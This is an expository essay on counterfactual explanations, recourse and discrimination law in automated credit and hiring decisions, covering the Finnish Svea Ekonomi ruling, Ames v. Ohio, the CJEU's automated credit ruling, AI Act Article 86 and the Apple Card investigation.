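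The lender could truthfully tell B2 either that a merit of 66 would have been enough for a loan or that a northern postcode would have been. The first explanation might help B2 with a later application, but only the second gives B2 grounds for a complaint, so a lender that can choose between them has a reason to mention merit. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection.

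The usual method of reporting the smallest change that would have reversed a decision can leave out discrimination. In an example from Huang and Grote, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. A program might classify the extra year as the smaller change and report only that. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the fact about race, because the employer should not have used it.

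A lender or employer can't easily provide every explanation that might matter. A woman who isn't white might be refused an interview that a white man with her record would have got, even though changing only her race or only her sex wouldn't have changed the decision. Checking every combination means rerunning the decision three times for two such characteristics and 1,023 times for ten, even if each has only one alternative value.

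Often the person also needs information that the model lacks. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected by employers for low-skill jobs after a personality test. Behm would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his condition lowered the result and didn't affect his work, and for that he had reports from previous jobs. Another applicant with the same result and the same explanation might have no such reports.

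In an invented medical case, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Learning that his diet led to the prediction helps him only if he also knows why diet matters and why his case is different. His thalassemia is overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense, and he can use the explanation to work out that this is the kind of evidence to look for.

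Counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding errors in the records. Suppose Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income on file. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she would notice the error, because her real ratio is already below that. But the bank might instead tell her how much more savings she would have needed, which wouldn't reveal the error. It would be much simpler to show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

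Huang and Grote's main proposal is to let each person query the model a limited number of times with changes they choose. A case worker who knows the model and the law would help them decide what to ask. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, so that people can see what the model does with corrected facts.

B2 would need only one query, a flip test on the postcode. B4 would learn nothing from that query unless the lender revealed scores as well as decisions. No query would help B5, whose complaint is about unequal pay. If the model's answers varied at random, people would also need enough queries to repeat each question.

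Queries have to be limited because someone who makes enough of them can reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Case workers cost money, and people who understand a model can learn to game it. Huang and Grote don't say how much expense and risk is acceptable. Their proposal does fix the most serious weakness of counterfactual explanations, which is that the organisation accused of a mistake decides which facts the accuser sees.

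### A refusal based on other people's records

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal dealt with a case much like B2's. In July 2015, the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. He was a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated area. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

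He asked the company for its reasons, and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the tribunal. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the company had used a statistical score that included gender, age, language and place of residence, without assessing the man's own finances. The tribunal ruled that this was direct multiple discrimination. It prohibited the practice in March 2018 and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

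It was enough that Svea Ekonomi had counted protected characteristics against the man. He didn't have to show that the company approved fewer men than women overall, or that he would have repaid. In *KKO:2018:39* (2018), a case about an employer that rejected an applicant because of obesity, the Supreme Court of Finland described the general order of proof. The applicant first had to provide evidence that the employer treated her worse than it would have treated others in a comparable situation. The employer then had to prove that it had objective reasons unrelated to discrimination. The person the applicant is compared with can be hypothetical, as in a flip test.

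Svea Ekonomi held the scoring method, so the man depended on what the company disclosed. In a separate decision, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the company to tell him about the logic of the automated decision and its role in the refusal, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

It makes more sense to read the tribunal's ruling as barring lenders from using sex, age or language in place of an applicant's own financial conduct than as a ban on judging people by statistics, since every prediction relies on them. Equinet also quotes the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman as calling the procedure "not exceptional", so other applicants may well have had grounds for the same complaint without knowing it.

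### One employee's claim in American law

Title VII, the main American law against discrimination at work, also protects individuals. Marlean Ames sued her employer, the Ohio Department of Youth Services, claiming it had favoured gay colleagues over her because she is heterosexual. The federal appeals court for her region required members of a majority group, unlike other plaintiffs, to show "background circumstances", such as statistics showing that the employer tended to discriminate against the majority.

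In June 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress had established "the same protections for every 'individual'" (quoted in OPB, *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim 'reverse discrimination' in employment*, 2025). The court sent Ames's case back to the lower courts, which had to judge it without the extra requirement.

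A plaintiff like Ames still has to make an initial case. According to the opinion (the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces its opening in *CIVIL RIGHTS*), one way is to show that she applied for an available job, she was qualified, and the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason, which she can try to show is a pretext. The employer holds most of the relevant files, but a court can order it to hand them over.

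Under the ruling, an employer can't answer an individual claim merely by showing that it treats the plaintiff's group well on average. Plaintiffs may still use group statistics as evidence, and American law has a separate kind of claim for policies that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. The ruling fits the case of the man in Binns's example, who lost an interview to women with similar qualifications, but it doesn't settle which qualifications count as similar.

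When a decision is automated, a flip test on the applicant's own file would presumably be strong evidence. An employer that can rerun its model, as Barach did in his hiring audit, can produce that evidence in seconds, but a rejected applicant may have to sue to get it.

### European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, people may be able to get some of this information without first making a case of discrimination. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right to contest certain fully automated decisions, express their point of view and have a human intervene. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the regulation barely explains how contesting a decision should work.

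The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified part of this in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

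According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that wouldn't be a concise and intelligible explanation.

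To get an explanation, she needs to show only that an automated decision of the relevant kind concerned her. She doesn't have to prove discrimination or a mistake. Dun & Bradstreet holds the data. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

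The most valuable part of the ruling seems to be the requirement to tell people which data a company used, because it could expose errors like the stranger's default in C's file. The suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and has the same weakness if the company picks the example. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people's rights under the GDPR could also let them ask their own questions and learn about disagreement between models. The ruling doesn't go that far, and an explanation doesn't oblige anyone to reverse the decision.

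Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including tools for assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The person has to show that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and that they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even if a member of staff made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR may not. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

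Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. As long as those rules don't apply, a lender can argue that its system doesn't count as high-risk and that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover it. An applicant complaining in December 2026 could more safely rely on the GDPR, at least if the decision was fully automated.

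### The Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the Apple Card, which Apple had launched with the bank Goldman Sachs, was a "sexist program". His credit limit was 20 times his wife's. That week, Fortune (2019) described similar reports from others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

A few days later his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), wrote in *About the Apple Card* that the couple shared all their financial accounts and that her credit score was higher than his. She added that she had had credit in the United States for far longer, had no debts and had never made a late payment. Apple Card representatives told her that her lower limit was "just the algorithm". A manager who knew about the tweets then raised it to match her husband's, without any real explanation.

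New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation that month and reported in 2021. According to Banking Dive, the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and the department called the bank's decisions "explainable, lawful, and consistent with the Bank's credit policy". FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* explains that the department looked for both intentional judgements based on sex and policies with unequal results.

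The complainants and the department made different comparisons:

| | The Heinemeier Hanssons | The department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People compared | A husband and wife | Women and men among about 400,000 New York applicants |
| Reason for treating them as similar | Shared accounts and assets, joint tax returns, credit scores | Similar credit characteristics |
| Outcome compared | Two credit limits | The bank's credit decisions in general |
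| Source of the data | Their own finances and the two limits | The bank's underwriting data and records, plus interviews |

Much of the disagreement was about who counts as similar. The couple compared household finances, while the bank assessed each spouse as a separate borrower. The department's head, Linda Lacewell, pointed out that people who are only authorised users of a spouse's account may wrongly believe they share the spouse's credit profile. That mistake could well explain many of the complaints, but it doesn't easily fit Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's account, since she said her credit history was longer than her husband's and her score higher.

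Matching people on their credit characteristics can also remove part of what the complainants objected to. Suppose that 80% of men and 40% of women have a long credit history in their own name, and that a bank gives high limits to 90% of people with a long history and 20% of everyone else, whatever their sex. An investigator who compares men and women with the same kind of history will find no difference, even though 76% of men and 48% of women get high limits overall. Whether this 28-point gap is unfair depends on why fewer women have a long history in their own name and whether a bank should have to allow for it. Clara's complaint about tenure raises the same question.

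The department found that similar women and men "generally" had similar outcomes, but some individual women may still have had much worse ones. A 20-fold difference between two people with shared finances is hard to dismiss as the result of falling on either side of a cut-off, so the couple had good grounds for asking for a review. But they couldn't tell from the two limits whether hers was too low or his was too high. The bank raised hers to match his, which ended the dispute without answering that question.

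The bank could have answered her by showing her the facts it had used and rerunning her application with her sex or the disputed facts changed. She wrote that she had no way to make her case. At the time, approved customers had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms. The companies changed that policy after the investigation began.
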